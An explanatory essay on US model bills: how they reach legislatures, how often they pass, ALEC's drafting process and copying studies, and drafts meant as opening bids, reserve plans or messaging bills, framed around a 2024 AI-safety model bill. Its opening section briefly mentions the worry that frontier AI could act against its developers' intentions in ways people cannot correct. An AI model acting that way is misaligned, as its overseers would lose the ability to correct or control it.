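# Model Legislation and What It Reveals About a Movement's Aims

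## What a model bill is and how it reaches a legislature

A model bill is a complete draft statute that someone outside a legislature writes and offers to legislators to introduce, adapt or borrow from. In the United States, professional bodies, companies, think tanks and campaign groups all write them, often before any legislator has agreed to sponsor them. Like a law, a model bill defines its terms, names an agency to enforce it and sets penalties. Because it is so precise, readers may take it as a statement of exactly what its authors would do with power.

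In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group founded the year before, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Critics read it and other drafts, which included permits, emergency powers and prison terms, as proof of what the whole AI safety movement wanted.

The AI safety movement is the loose set of organisations and people who seek to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They worry that such systems could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or could act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Some members want regulation because they doubt that companies will restrain themselves. A company that delays a release for more testing falls behind its rivals, while the public would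 bear much of the damage from an accident. Other members put more trust in technical research or voluntary standards, and those who do want laws disagree about how strict they should be. Some would only require companies to publish their safety plans, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute advocates an international halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

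### From draft to statute

The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022), a guide for journalists, defines a model bill as one that its authors intend to be replicated in multiple states. Most model bills fit that description, but a group can also write one for Congress, as the Center for AI Policy did. The path to a legislature is much the same in both cases. *Wisconsin’s Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021), written for the Wisconsin legislature's research bureau, describes that path in the state. One draft that became law there is the Uniform Trust Code, a comprehensive law of trusts.

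Drafting comes first. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, adopted the Uniform Trust Code in 2000. For each act, the commission hires an expert, usually a law professor, to write the text. A committee of commissioners then works through it at open meetings, which industries and other interested groups may attend. Study and drafting together generally take at least three years. An interest group, by contrast, can draft a model bill in private and as fast as it likes.

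The draft then needs a sponsor. Anyone may write a bill, publish it and lobby for it, but only a legislator or, in some states, a legislative committee can introduce it. In Kansas, committees introduced 143 of the 157 bills that became law in 2026, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2026* (2026). Wisconsin's delegation to the Uniform Law Commission includes four sitting legislators who could sponsor a uniform act, whereas an interest group has to find a sponsor. Michael Squires, a journalist who worked on an investigation of copied bills, told the National Press Foundation that state legislators agree to sponsor model bills because many of them serve part-time with little staff and want something to point to when they run for re-election. A model bill is already written, usually suits their politics and may help them attract donors. Squires added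 that almost nobody documents how such a bill reaches a legislator, so the public can know who sponsored it without knowing who wrote it.

A legislature's own lawyers usually review the text before a sponsor introduces it. In Wisconsin, they fit the draft to the state's conventions, add provisions to amend or repeal existing statutes that would conflict with it, and correct passages they find unclear. Once introduced, the bill has no special status. It goes to a committee of legislators, who may hold hearings, change it, send it to the full chamber or take no action.

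Bills that survive the committee often change again. Gary and Rosenberg report that in Wisconsin the state bar frequently asks for changes to uniform acts, and that legislators add amendments too, for example to keep an exception that existing law allows. Sometimes the changes are so extensive that the result no longer counts as the uniform act. Wisconsin enacted a modified version of the trust code in its 2013 session, thirteen years after the commission adopted it. The state's version has its own provisions on directed trusts, in which someone other than the trustee holds some of the powers.

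There is some evidence that this rewriting is worth the trouble. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* describes a study by the political scientist Joshua Jansa and co-author Robert Dorrell Jr. of three policies that nearly every state has adopted, on bullying, youth vaping and organ donor registration. They measured how much of each state's law repeated the text of other states' laws, and compared that with survey and registration data on results. Copying was associated with a reduction in success of about 12%. The study does not explain the gap, but Jansa suggests that negotiation brings in people who foresee problems and who later have a stake in making the law work.

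The final steps are the votes and the signature. In Congress, both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026), which draws on official records, tracks a recent example, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed the bill with its own substitute text on 19 November 2026. The House agreed to the Senate's version on 1 December, by 249 votes to 176, and the president signed it two days later.

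### How many bills get through

Few bills become law. Members of the current Congress, which began in January 2025, have introduced about 17,500 bills, and 149 of them, less than 1%, had become law by 2 December 2026, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). About 87% had not moved since being referred to a committee. Any bill still pending at the end of the two-year term dies, and a sponsor who wants to try again has to start over, according to the University of Central Florida's *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*.

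DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 laws by mid-October, the second-fewest of any Congress in four decades. But a model bill's chances would not be much better in a normal Congress. The average since 1981 is 455 laws per term, which would still be under 3% of 17,500 bills.

State legislatures pass a larger share of their bills, though the share varies widely. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026) compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia as of 17 August 2026 and found a median enactment rate of 19.5%. Excluding Arkansas, which held only a short budget session, rates ranged from 1.1% in Minnesota to almost 70% in Colorado. Several legislatures were still sitting, so their figures may rise. The median also doesn't show how many of the bills come from states that pass very few of them. New Jersey had the most new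 bills of any state, 9,742, and had enacted 280. Across all states, Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) counted 130,120 bills introduced and 15,951 enacted in the first half of 2025, or about 12%.

All these rates depend on which bills the counter includes. For Kansas, van Erven counts 172 laws out of 707 bills, or 24.3%. The Kansas Legislative Research Department counts 157 out of 1,186, or 13.2%. Its total covers every bill alive in the 2026 session, including 557 left over from 2025. By either method, most bills in most states fail.

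The counts miss bills that fail on their own but whose contents become law as part of another bill. Chris Deluzio, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, told TribLive (2026) that committee members can put their provisions into "must-pass" legislation such as the annual defense bill. "You can't have an ego about how it gets passed," Deluzio said. Two bills by Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from the same state, became law as parts of other bills.

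The odds are so long that a draft's failure is poor evidence that its authors never wanted it to pass. Many authors therefore write knowing that their bill will probably fail, and some have purposes other than passage, such as announcing a position or setting up a court case.

### Documents that are easy to confuse

Several kinds of document look alike but differ in who has approved the text and in whether anyone expects a legislature to adopt it word for word.

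| Document | Who approves the text | Is word-for-word adoption the aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | State-appointed commissioners, with one vote per state | Yes, as nearly as possible |
| Model act of the same commission | The same commissioners | No, partial adoption is enough |
| Model Penal Code | The Council and members of the American Law Institute | No, states may take parts |
| Shared State Legislation | A committee of state officials selects it without endorsing it | No, it is a source of ideas |
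| Interest-group model bill | The group, by its own procedure | It varies |
| Discussion draft | The legislators who publish it | No, they are asking for comments |
| Introduced bill | The sponsor at first, and the legislature if it passes | The sponsor may hope so, but amendment is normal |

Uniform acts go through the most demanding approval process. The Uniform Law Commission, which dates from 1892, has produced more than 300 acts. Its members review each draft section by section at two or more annual meetings, and then the states vote. The commission says approval requires a majority of the states present and at least twenty states. *What is a Uniform Act?* limits the label "uniform" to acts that there is good reason to expect many states to enact and that have uniform provisions as a principal objective. *What is a Model Act?* applies the label "model" to acts that can substantially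 achieve their purposes even if not every state adopts them in full.

The commission tries to avoid politically controversial subjects, but its record is still mixed. Every state has adopted all or part of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business transactions. Only Wisconsin enacted the Uniform Marital Property Act of 1983, and the commission later relabelled it a model act. Gary and Rosenberg also mention a 2002 revision of two articles of the commercial code, which the commission approved by formal vote after years of consultation. Industry opposed the revision, no state enacted it in eight years, and the commission withdrew it in 2011.

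The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, lawyers and law professors, wrote the Model Penal Code. The institute's Council and its membership both have to approve a text, according to its *How ALI Works*. The institute adopted the code's Official Draft at its 1962 annual meeting, according to its *Model Penal Code*. Friedman (2024) describes the code as a complete criminal code that states could adopt in whole or in part. States adopted parts of it. Robinson and Dubber (2007), in *The American Model Penal Code*, list 34 state codes from the following two decades that show its influence. The drafters had generally rejected the felony murder rule, which in its broadest form makes any killing during a felony a murder, but most states kept it. Few states adopted the code's sections on sentencing and prisons.

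The code also shows the risk of inferring aims directly from a text. Its drafters built their system of punishment around treatment and correction, which left no place for execution, yet they did not condemn the death penalty. They included a bracketed section that seriously restricted its use, and that section later became the basis for several death penalty statutes. Robinson and Dubber treat this as an example of the drafters' pragmatism, because they often gave up theoretical consistency to reform American criminal law. The project's funder may also have influenced the code. Friedman, working from unpublished archives, argues that the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the project, did so both directly and indirectly.

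Shared State Legislation, formerly Suggested State Legislation, is an annual collection of laws that states have already adopted, though it is easy to mistake for a set of model bills. The Council of State Governments has run it since 1941. A committee of state officials meets twice a year to review adopted laws and choose some to circulate. The Council says it neither drafts model legislation nor endorses the laws it shares, so inclusion shows only that the committee thought other states might like to see the text.

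Discussion drafts and introduced bills come from inside the legislature. Legislators publish a discussion draft to collect comments before they introduce a bill, so its wording is provisional. An introduced bill has a number and at least one named sponsor. It may still contain passages that the sponsor would give up in negotiations, and until a chamber votes on it, it commits only its sponsors.

Interest groups have no common procedure for producing model bills. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and companies, adopts its drafts in batches, and ALEC (2026) reported 74 new model policies from that year's annual meeting. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, offers states a library of drafts called *Model Legislation*, with titles such as the Affordable and Reliable Electricity Act. Some groups want their text enacted unchanged,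 while others are content if a legislator uses one section. Micheli, in *Micheli Files*, observes that interest groups and bill drafters sometimes turn to uniform acts, model laws and the statutes of other states, so a provision may come from a template rather than from the group itself. Nobody outside the group has to approve the draft. Other AI safety organisations, for example, had no vote on the bill that the Center for AI Policy published.

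## How ALEC's model bills work and how often they pass

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is the best-known source of model bills in the United States. Conservative activists and state legislators founded it in 1973 to spread conservative policies from state to state. Its library now holds more than 1,000 model policies, and those it approved at its 2026 annual meeting ranged from wakeboarding safety to the use of AI in mental health care. Because ALEC has a settled procedure and several groups of researchers and journalists have counted its bills, its record is good evidence of what happens to drafts meant to become law.

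### From task force to statehouse

ALEC's members are state legislators, companies, trade associations and think tanks. In 2019, legislators paid $100 for a two-year membership, while private-sector members paid at least $12,000 to join and another $5,000 for a seat on a task force, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation. Nearly a third of US state legislators belong, according to ALEC's *American Legislative Exchange Council Transparency and Public Engagement* (2013, updated October 2026).

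Eleven task forces draft ALEC's model bills. Each has its own subject, and a legislator and a private-sector member typically chair it together. Members receive the texts in advance. Kjose (2011) sent the civil justice task force its papers, *35 Day Mailing*, five weeks before a meeting in Cincinnati. One of the drafts, the Phantom Damages Elimination Act, would have tied an injured person's compensation to the medical expenses actually paid instead of the listed price. The agenda assigned the discussion to Victor Schwartz, the task force's private-sector chair and a partner in a law firm that represents companies in such cases. Members were to discuss the draft in April and vote on a final version at the annual meeting.

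Only a legislator can formally submit a draft. Legislators and private-sector members then vote separately, and the draft must pass both votes, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. ALEC's *Telecommunications and Information Technology Task Force Meeting Minutes* record one such vote in 2010. Speakers from the travel company Expedia and the Tax Foundation, a think tank, addressed the task force about a proposed bill. A legislator proposed an amendment and then withdrew it, and the legislators and private-sector members each passed the bill without opposition. If a draft passes, ALEC's board, which consists entirely of legislators, makes the final decision.

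ALEC and its critics disagree about who controls this process. ALEC stresses that legislators submit every draft and approve every model. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez cites a New York Times report that corporate members had sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators preferred. The study also quotes ALEC's own policy director, who said that outside sources, companies, attorneys and legislative counsels wrote most of the bills. These accounts are compatible because companies can write models and, under the double vote, block them, but cannot pass one without the legislators' approval.

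ALEC publishes every model bill it adopts, and each expires after ten years unless members renew it. Its deliberations are more private, and in 2017 it barred a reporter from watching its task forces work.

Legislators then take the models home and introduce them, and ALEC's name need not appear on the bill. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled finding ideas at ALEC meetings. "Then I'd take them back to Wisconsin, disguise them a little bit," Thompson said, and "declare that 'It's mine.'" Sometimes even the sponsors do not know where a text came from. For a two-year investigation of copied bills published in 2019, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half knew that they had sponsored model legislation, while another 20 did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of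 the bill. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 copied bills from various groups, all but one as a co-sponsor. Pennsylvania legislators recruit co-sponsors with short memos that include neither the bill's text nor its author's name.

### The Castle Doctrine Act in Oklahoma

The history of the Castle Doctrine Act shows the full path of an ALEC model bill. The act allows people to use deadly force against an intruder in a home or vehicle. It also lets a person who reasonably fears serious harm fight back without first trying to retreat, which is why such laws are known as "Stand Your Ground" laws.

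Florida passed the original law in 2005. Two ALEC members sponsored it, and the National Rifle Association pushed for it. Months later, ALEC's criminal justice task force turned the law into a model bill. Adam Peshek, the director of ALEC's education task force, told Education Week (2012) that a large part of what ALEC does is take an idea from one state and offer it to others.

In 2011 Steve Vaughan, a Republican representative in Oklahoma, sponsored House Bill 1439. For Brookings' *ALEC’s Influence over Lawmaking in State Legislatures* (2013), Molly Jackman searched for copies of ALEC's model bills. She lists Vaughan's bill as one of two Castle Doctrine bills that became law in the 2011–2012 session, along with one in Pennsylvania.

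Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, compared Oklahoma's law with ALEC's model. Entire passages are identical. One difference is that Oklahoma's law also protects business owners. Jansa and Garrett calculated a cosine similarity of 0.948 between the two texts, where 1 is the maximum.

Cosine similarity treats each text as a list of word counts. For every word, the computer multiplies its count in one text by its count in the other, and it adds up the results. It then divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts:

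cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

For example, "stand your ground" and "stand your ground here" share three words, so they score 3 / (√3 × √4), or about 0.87. A score of 0.948 between two whole statutes means that they use nearly the same words in nearly the same proportions, not that 94.8% of the text is identical. The score doesn't depend on word order, so "the owner may shoot the intruder" and "the intruder may shoot the owner" would score exactly 1. It also doesn't measure legal importance. Adding business owners takes few words but extends the law to a new group of people.

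The match also doesn't show which text Oklahoma's drafters worked from. ALEC had based its model on Florida's statute, so someone copying directly from Florida could have produced a very similar text.

ALEC's Stand Your Ground model later did the organisation considerable damage. In 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watchman in Florida, shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed 17-year-old, and the case drew national attention to such laws. Walmart, Coca-Cola, Kraft and other companies left ALEC, which closed the task force responsible and took the model off its website.

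### Matching two passages by computer

Tracing copying across many thousands of bills requires a method that accounts for word order. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It looks for the stretch of text that two documents share most closely, while allowing for small differences. Each matching word adds 3 points, each pair of differing words subtracts 2, and each word that appears in only one of the texts subtracts 3.

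The example is the best-scoring match between the openings of an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill, both on a compact among states for a balanced budget.

| Alaska | North Carolina | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| is amended by adding | is amended by adding | +12 | 12 |
| (no word) | a | −3 | 9 |
| new | new | +3 | 12 |
| sections | article | −2 | 10 |
| to read: article | to read: article | +9 | 19 |
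| 6. | 80. | −2 | 17 |
| compact for a balanced budget | compact for a balanced budget | +15 | 32 |

If the algorithm had stopped at "adding", it would have found a perfect match worth 12 points. The last five words alone would have scored 15. The longer match scores higher than either, even with three small penalties. Including the words before "is" would lower the total because they differ in the two bills.

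The main problem with the method is that it also gives points for standard drafting language, which appears in bills on every subject. In this example, that language accounts for the first 17 of the 32 points. Linder and colleagues therefore compare each match with 1,000 others chosen at random and reduce its score according to its average similarity to them. If that average were 0.5, the score would fall from 32 to 16.

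They applied the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, comparing each bill with the 500 that a search engine ranked as most similar. Of roughly 225 million pairs, half had an unadjusted score of 18 or less, and only about 1.3 million scored above 100. They tested the scores on 1,000 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had sorted into tables by topic. Pairs that scored well above 100 were very likely to come from the same table, but most pairs from the same table scored lower than that, so a search for high scores would miss them. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar policies, but a low score is weak evidence that they do not.

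The newspapers' investigation used a simpler test. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from groups' websites, news coverage and interviews, and compared them with nearly a million bills introduced between 2010 and October 2018. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the computer compared a bill with a model only if they shared a keyword, and then looked for shared strings of at least six words. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the longest shared string and the number of shorter ones. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more, but estimated that another 10,000 with lower scores were probably copies too.

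### Who copies, and from whom

ALEC has long presented itself as the answer to state legislators' shortage of time and staff. In *ALEC has tremendous influence in state legislatures. Here's why*, Hertel-Fernandez (2013) quotes an early ALEC director on a legislator in Boise, Idaho: "with little more than a desk and a phone, we're all there is."

The 2014 study by Hertel-Fernandez tested whether this shortage explains who uses ALEC's bills. Its main source was a leaked ALEC document that listed the model bills each state had introduced and enacted in 1995, with 231 enactments in all. Virginia had the most, with 21, and the median state had three. Hertel-Fernandez combined the list with a 1995 survey of legislators in 49 states. States enacted more ALEC bills when their legislators were more conservative, counted business rather than labour among their strongest supporters, and spent less of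 their time on policy. Time spent on policy had the largest effect. The statistical model predicts about 14 enactments in the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two in the state where they spent the largest.

Hertel-Fernandez then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Just over half had written or sponsored at least one ALEC bill, as had about 36% of non-Republicans. On average, 15% of a legislator's bills matched an ALEC model, but the median was only 3%, so a minority of heavy users pulled up the average. Committee leaders, who have more staff, used the models less. Among the most conservative legislators, the predicted share of their bills that matched a model was 35% for those with no leadership role and 10% for those with three or more.

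Some sponsors might introduce ALEC bills only to show support for business, knowing the bills will fail. Hertel-Fernandez checked this by repeating the analysis with only the bills that became law. Legislators without leadership roles still relied on ALEC more, so bills introduced only for show do not explain the pattern.

The study has limits, most of which Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges. It covers a single year, shows correlation rather than causation, and relies on ALEC's own list, although nearly all the entries in the ten states matched real legislation. One of its findings also conflicts with work by the political scientist Mary Kroeger, who, according to Jansa and Garrett, found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills.

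Evidence from laws outside ALEC's programme supports the idea that a legislature's resources affect how much it copies. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, studied nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. Legislatures with shorter sessions, lower pay and less staff copied more text from states that had acted earlier. Low spending on staff was the most likely reason, though the results on that point were inconclusive. They also describe a Missouri bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error copied from an ALEC model that careful reading would have caught. The legislature passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

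Estimates of how much of this copied text comes from interest groups depend on which bills the researcher picks. Jansa and Garrett took every state law on two subjects, self-defence and limits on insurance coverage for abortion, and linked each law to the earlier text it most resembled. In both cases the interest group's model bill was more central in the network than any state's law. But they had chosen two subjects on which a group had campaigned with a model bill.

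*Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (Kroeger, Karch and Callaghan, 2022) compared more than 1,000 model bills with more than 2,400 state bills that challenged 12 national policies. Legislators were more likely to write their own text or borrow from another state than to use a model. This broader comparison is better evidence about ordinary practice, at least for bills that resist federal policy, and it suggests that interest groups do not write most state legislation. The categories overlap, though, because a state that copies its neighbour may be indirectly copying a model, and a model such as the Castle Doctrine Act may itself be a copy of a state's law.

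### How many become law

The four counts in the table give an idea of how often copied bills pass. The first row uses ALEC's own figures, as Hertel-Fernandez reports them. The second row comes from Jackman, who searched for exact phrases from 169 models that ALEC Exposed, a website critical of ALEC, had marked as the most significant. The last two rows come from the newspapers' investigation.

| Count | Period | Models searched | Bills introduced | Became law | Share |
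|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's own figures | 2009 | Not applicable | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Jackman, for Brookings | 2011–2012 | 169 | 132 | 12 | 9% |
| Investigation, ALEC bills only | 2010–2018 | 1,120 | Nearly 2,900 | Over 600 | 21% |
| Investigation, all groups | 2010–2018 | Over 2,100 | About 10,000 | Over 2,100 | 21% |

Jackman called the 9% rate strikingly high because Congress passed less than 2% of its bills in the same period, but other state bills would be a fairer comparison. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Roadmap to ALEC's Model Bills in State Legislatures* (2013) reports that states passed 29,000 laws in 2012, and the newspapers estimated that legislators introduce roughly 100,000 state bills a year. These rough figures come from different counts, but they suggest that ALEC's bills did worse than average in Jackman's session. Even the 21% rate is close to the 2026 state median of 19.5%.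 A bill copied from a model seems to have about the same chance of passing as any other.

ALEC's advantage is that it can offer the same text to fifty legislatures. Its Asbestos Transparency Act, for example, makes people with an asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. Legislators in at least 32 states have introduced the bill since 2012. Twelve states have enacted it, and Colorado rejected it twice.

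The investigation's 21% is also easy to misread. It is the share of copied bills that became law after a legislator had introduced them. It is not the share of drafts that succeeded. A draft that nobody sponsored does not appear in the calculation at all, while one that legislators introduced in 32 states counts at least 32 times. (That the reporters had about 2,100 models and also found about 2,100 laws is a coincidence.)

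Jackman's figures allow a rough estimate of how many models were sponsored and how many passed. The five most popular models account for at least 60 of the 132 bills. Even if each of the other 72 bills copied a different model, only 77 of the 169 models had a sponsor, so at least 92, more than half, had none. Two models passed in two states each, so the 12 laws came from at most ten models, or no more than 6% of the total, during the session. Others may have passed in other years, or in wording that an exact search would miss. Still, the rate is low for models that a watchdog had picked out as significant, from an organisation with members in every legislature.

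The newspapers' method also missed bills that took an idea from a model but expressed it in different language. This may be why the investigation found only about 330 ALEC bills a year when ALEC had counted 826 in 2009, although ALEC also had a reason to count generously. A model's ideas can also be adopted even when the bill fails. In 2017 the office of Wisconsin's Assembly speaker asked the legislature's lawyers to draft a campus speech bill exactly as written in an attached document, whose text came from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Arizona. The bill failed, but Wisconsin put its ideas into new university rules. The investigation counted such cases as failures.

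Researchers find far more shared text when they compare bills with one another instead of with a list of known models. In a later search of nearly 1.2 million bills, the Center for Public Integrity found at least 47,000 that overlapped significantly with a bill in another state. That figure can overcount model bills, because it includes text that states borrowed from each other without any interest group's help.

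### What the record implies about ALEC's aims

ALEC wants its bills to pass. It kept a scorecard of enactments as early as 1995, and it provides research and expert witnesses to legislators who sponsor its models. In one newsletter, ALEC boasted of its legislative successes and told members that "nowhere else can you get a return that high." Its model asbestos bill was good evidence that it wanted such a law. Mark Behrens, a lawyer who co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force, testified for the bill in at least 13 states.

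It is harder to tell whose aims a model bill expresses. ALEC states that its models may or may not reflect the position of any individual member. Its structure makes this plausible, even though the disclaimer is convenient for a lobbying organisation. Hertel-Fernandez points out that companies can pursue their own interests in one task force without having to satisfy the members of the others. The response to the Castle Doctrine Act also supports ALEC's statement. According to Brookings, about 60 companies and almost 400 legislators cut ties with ALEC within two years. Jackman argues that the companies had joined to influence matters such as liability and environmental law, and that a fight over guns put those goals at risk. Treating the self-defence bill as the aim of every company in ALEC would therefore have misrepresented many of them.

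A bill written to pass can also ask for less than its drafters want. In 2011 Arizona created a school voucher for students with disabilities, in a law that borrowed language from ALEC, the Goldwater Institute and another group. Legislators extended the vouchers step by step, eventually to all students, but voters rejected the final expansion by 65% to 35% in 2018. Goldwater's chief executive told reporters that the best way to introduce a big idea was to start small and grow. Nothing in the first bill's text pointed to later expansion. Hertel-Fernandez argues more generally that even leaked documents do not settle what businesses want for its own sake and what they ask for strategically.

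These features make ALEC a poor guide to a draft that has no sponsor. A legislator submits every ALEC model, other legislators vote on it twice, and ALEC's members are there to introduce it. Each step tends to remove text that no politician would carry, so the final version is a reasonable guide to what ALEC thinks it can get. An advocacy group that publishes a bill before finding a sponsor, as the Center for AI Policy did in 2024, skips these steps. Its draft may contain a severe provision because the group wants that provision, expects to bargain it away, or wants to show that such a law can be written. A reader can't use ALEC's success rate to determine which is true, since it covers only bills that legislators had already agreed to introduce.

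## Drafts written for purposes other than passage

Unlike ALEC, some authors write drafts they do not expect any legislature to adopt as written. They may be asking for more than they hope to get, preparing for an emergency, announcing a position or trying to provoke a lawsuit. The purpose affects how closely the text matches what its author wants, so a reader who mistakes the purpose will probably misjudge the author's aims.

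### Opening bids

An opening bid is a demand for more than its author would accept, made because the author expects to bargain. A group that would settle for a minimum wage of $15 might draft a bill for $20. If it asked for $15, opponents would push for something lower, so the higher figure gives it room to make concessions.

The draft then overstates what the group would settle for, but it does not show what it would like best. The bill would be the same whether the group would be delighted with $20 or thinks that $17 is ideal and that $20 would cost jobs.

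Negotiators rarely admit that they are asking for too much, so clear examples are hard to find. President Joe Biden's 2021 infrastructure plan, a spending proposal rather than a model bill, comes close. Biden proposed more than $2 trillion in spending at the end of March. A week later he said, "Debate is welcome. Compromise is inevitable. Changes are certain." In May the White House cut its offer to $1.7 trillion, and the law he signed in November contained about $550 billion in new spending. But Biden had not given up on everything the deal left out, and Democrats put some of it, including home care for elderly and disabled people, into a second bill.

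A movement's acceptance of less than it asked for is weak evidence that the larger demand was only a bargaining position. *Betting on the Tortoise* (Foster, Solomon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the campaign for same-sex marriage won civil unions in Vermont in 2000, after the state's highest court told the legislature to enact either same-sex marriage or civil unions. Campaigners kept working for marriage, which the legislature approved in 2009. The study looked at ten major national policy changes and found that, on average, each followed at least 40 smaller wins over about 25 years. A movement with a distant goal may spend most of its years proposing laws that fall short of it.

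An author may also ask for less at the start, as the backers of Arizona's school vouchers did. Swagel (2009), a Treasury official during the financial crisis, recalls that the Bush administration proposed tax rebates in January 2008. It would have preferred a longer-lasting policy but saw no political prospect of a permanent tax cut. It promised not to fight for "Bush-style" tax policy, and the rebates became law by mid-February.

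Some authors write an extreme draft to influence the public rather than a negotiator. They hope to move the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed, so that a milder bill will look reasonable. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such attempts usually fail because people overestimate how well they can predict the indirect effects of what they say. That is a good reason not to write a bill for this purpose, but someone who expected the strategy to work may still have done so.

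### Reserve plans

A reserve plan is a draft kept ready for a crisis. The best-known argument for writing one is in the preface that the economist Milton Friedman added in 1982 to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman argued that governments resist change and that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces it. What people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He concluded that writers like himself should develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them available until "the politically impossible" becomes "politically inevitable".

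Friedman acknowledged that this had achieved little. The 1962 book listed fourteen government activities he considered unjustified, including tariffs, farm price supports and the peacetime draft. Twenty years later, only the draft had ended. He also thought that experience, such as the Vietnam War and inflation, had changed public opinion more than any book had. According to Carolina Journal, the economist Edward Lopez has argued that Friedman did not mean that reform is impossible without a crisis. That is hard to reconcile with the wording of the preface, although the phrase "or perceived" allows many situations to count as a crisis.

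The political scientist John Kingdon described the process in more detail in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, policymaking consists of three separate streams: problems, policies and politics. A policy window is a brief opportunity to join them, when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have a motive to adopt it.

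Advocates need to draft early because they may not have time to do so later. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that politicians' attention moves from one issue to the next much faster than anyone can work out a major reform, which may take years or decades. By the time a window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Crossley (2022), in *The opening of a policy window*, quotes a policy analyst from Kingdon's book who compared advocates to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who will miss it if they are not ready to paddle.

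Kingdon's theory is more demanding than Friedman's because specialists have to discuss a proposal, revise it and get used to it before the window opens, a process Kingdon called softening up. A bill that a group wrote alone and never revised would not be ready in this sense. Cairney notes, however, that in a very deep crisis politicians may stop listening to the established experts and accept an idea that has not been softened up. Some windows are also predictable, and a study of Canada found that elections were the most frequent kind.

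The US Treasury wrote a contingency plan in the spring of 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. In a memo that went through more than a dozen versions, Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, listed four things the government could do if the banking system ran short of capital. It could buy the banks' bad assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee. They had in mind a fund of $500 billion. Officials called these the "break-the-glass" options. All four needed approval from Congress, and Swagel writes that there was no prospect of it unless the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve announced that the financial system was close to collapse.

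That September they did something very similar. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) reports that Congress took about three weeks to approve the Troubled Asset Relief Program, worth up to $700 billion. The plan failed in a vote on 29 September, the stock market fell sharply, and the president signed a version into law on 3 October. Ten days later the Treasury announced that it would invest directly in banks. Direct investment was the third option in the memo, although the programme took its name from the first. Salon's *The $700 billion bailout inside story* (2009) also traces the programme's main elements to the planning of March 2008.

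The Treasury and Friedman were both waiting for a crisis, but for different reasons. Treasury officials wanted to spend $500 billion on banks only in a crisis, and they worried that rescues would encourage reckless lending. Friedman wanted to abolish tariffs immediately and was waiting only because politicians would not agree. A reader who finds emergency powers in a draft therefore needs to know whether its drafters think an emergency would justify those powers or only make them possible to pass.

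Publishing such a draft too early can backfire. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 essay about lobbying in Washington, advises people who want radical change to wait for a suitable crisis, remind policymakers that they predicted it, and then point to "a binder of policy proposals". It warns that advocates lose credibility with policymakers if they ask for something radical without seeming to realise how radical it is. One reader replied that policymakers are usually happy to help if advocates openly admit that they are trying to move the Overton window slowly. On either view, advocates with a reserve plan have good reason to label it as one.

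### Messaging bills

A messaging bill is one introduced mainly to state a position, with little expectation that it will pass. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew explained why legislators bother. He treated members of Congress as people who mainly want to be re-elected, and described three activities that help them: advertising themselves, claiming credit for benefits and taking positions. Voters can rarely tell whether one member out of 535 changed an outcome, but they can easily find out what that member said, so taking a popular position is worthwhile even if it changes nothing.

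Another political scientist, Frances Lee, argues in *Insecure Majorities* (2016) that whole parties also have a reason to write bills for purposes other than passage, because since about 1980 both parties have had a realistic chance of winning control of Congress at the next election. A minority party that helps to pass laws makes the majority look competent, so it often gains more from bills and votes that show voters how the parties differ. Interest groups have a similar incentive, because a published bill shows members and donors what the group stands for, and a group can publish one without a majority.

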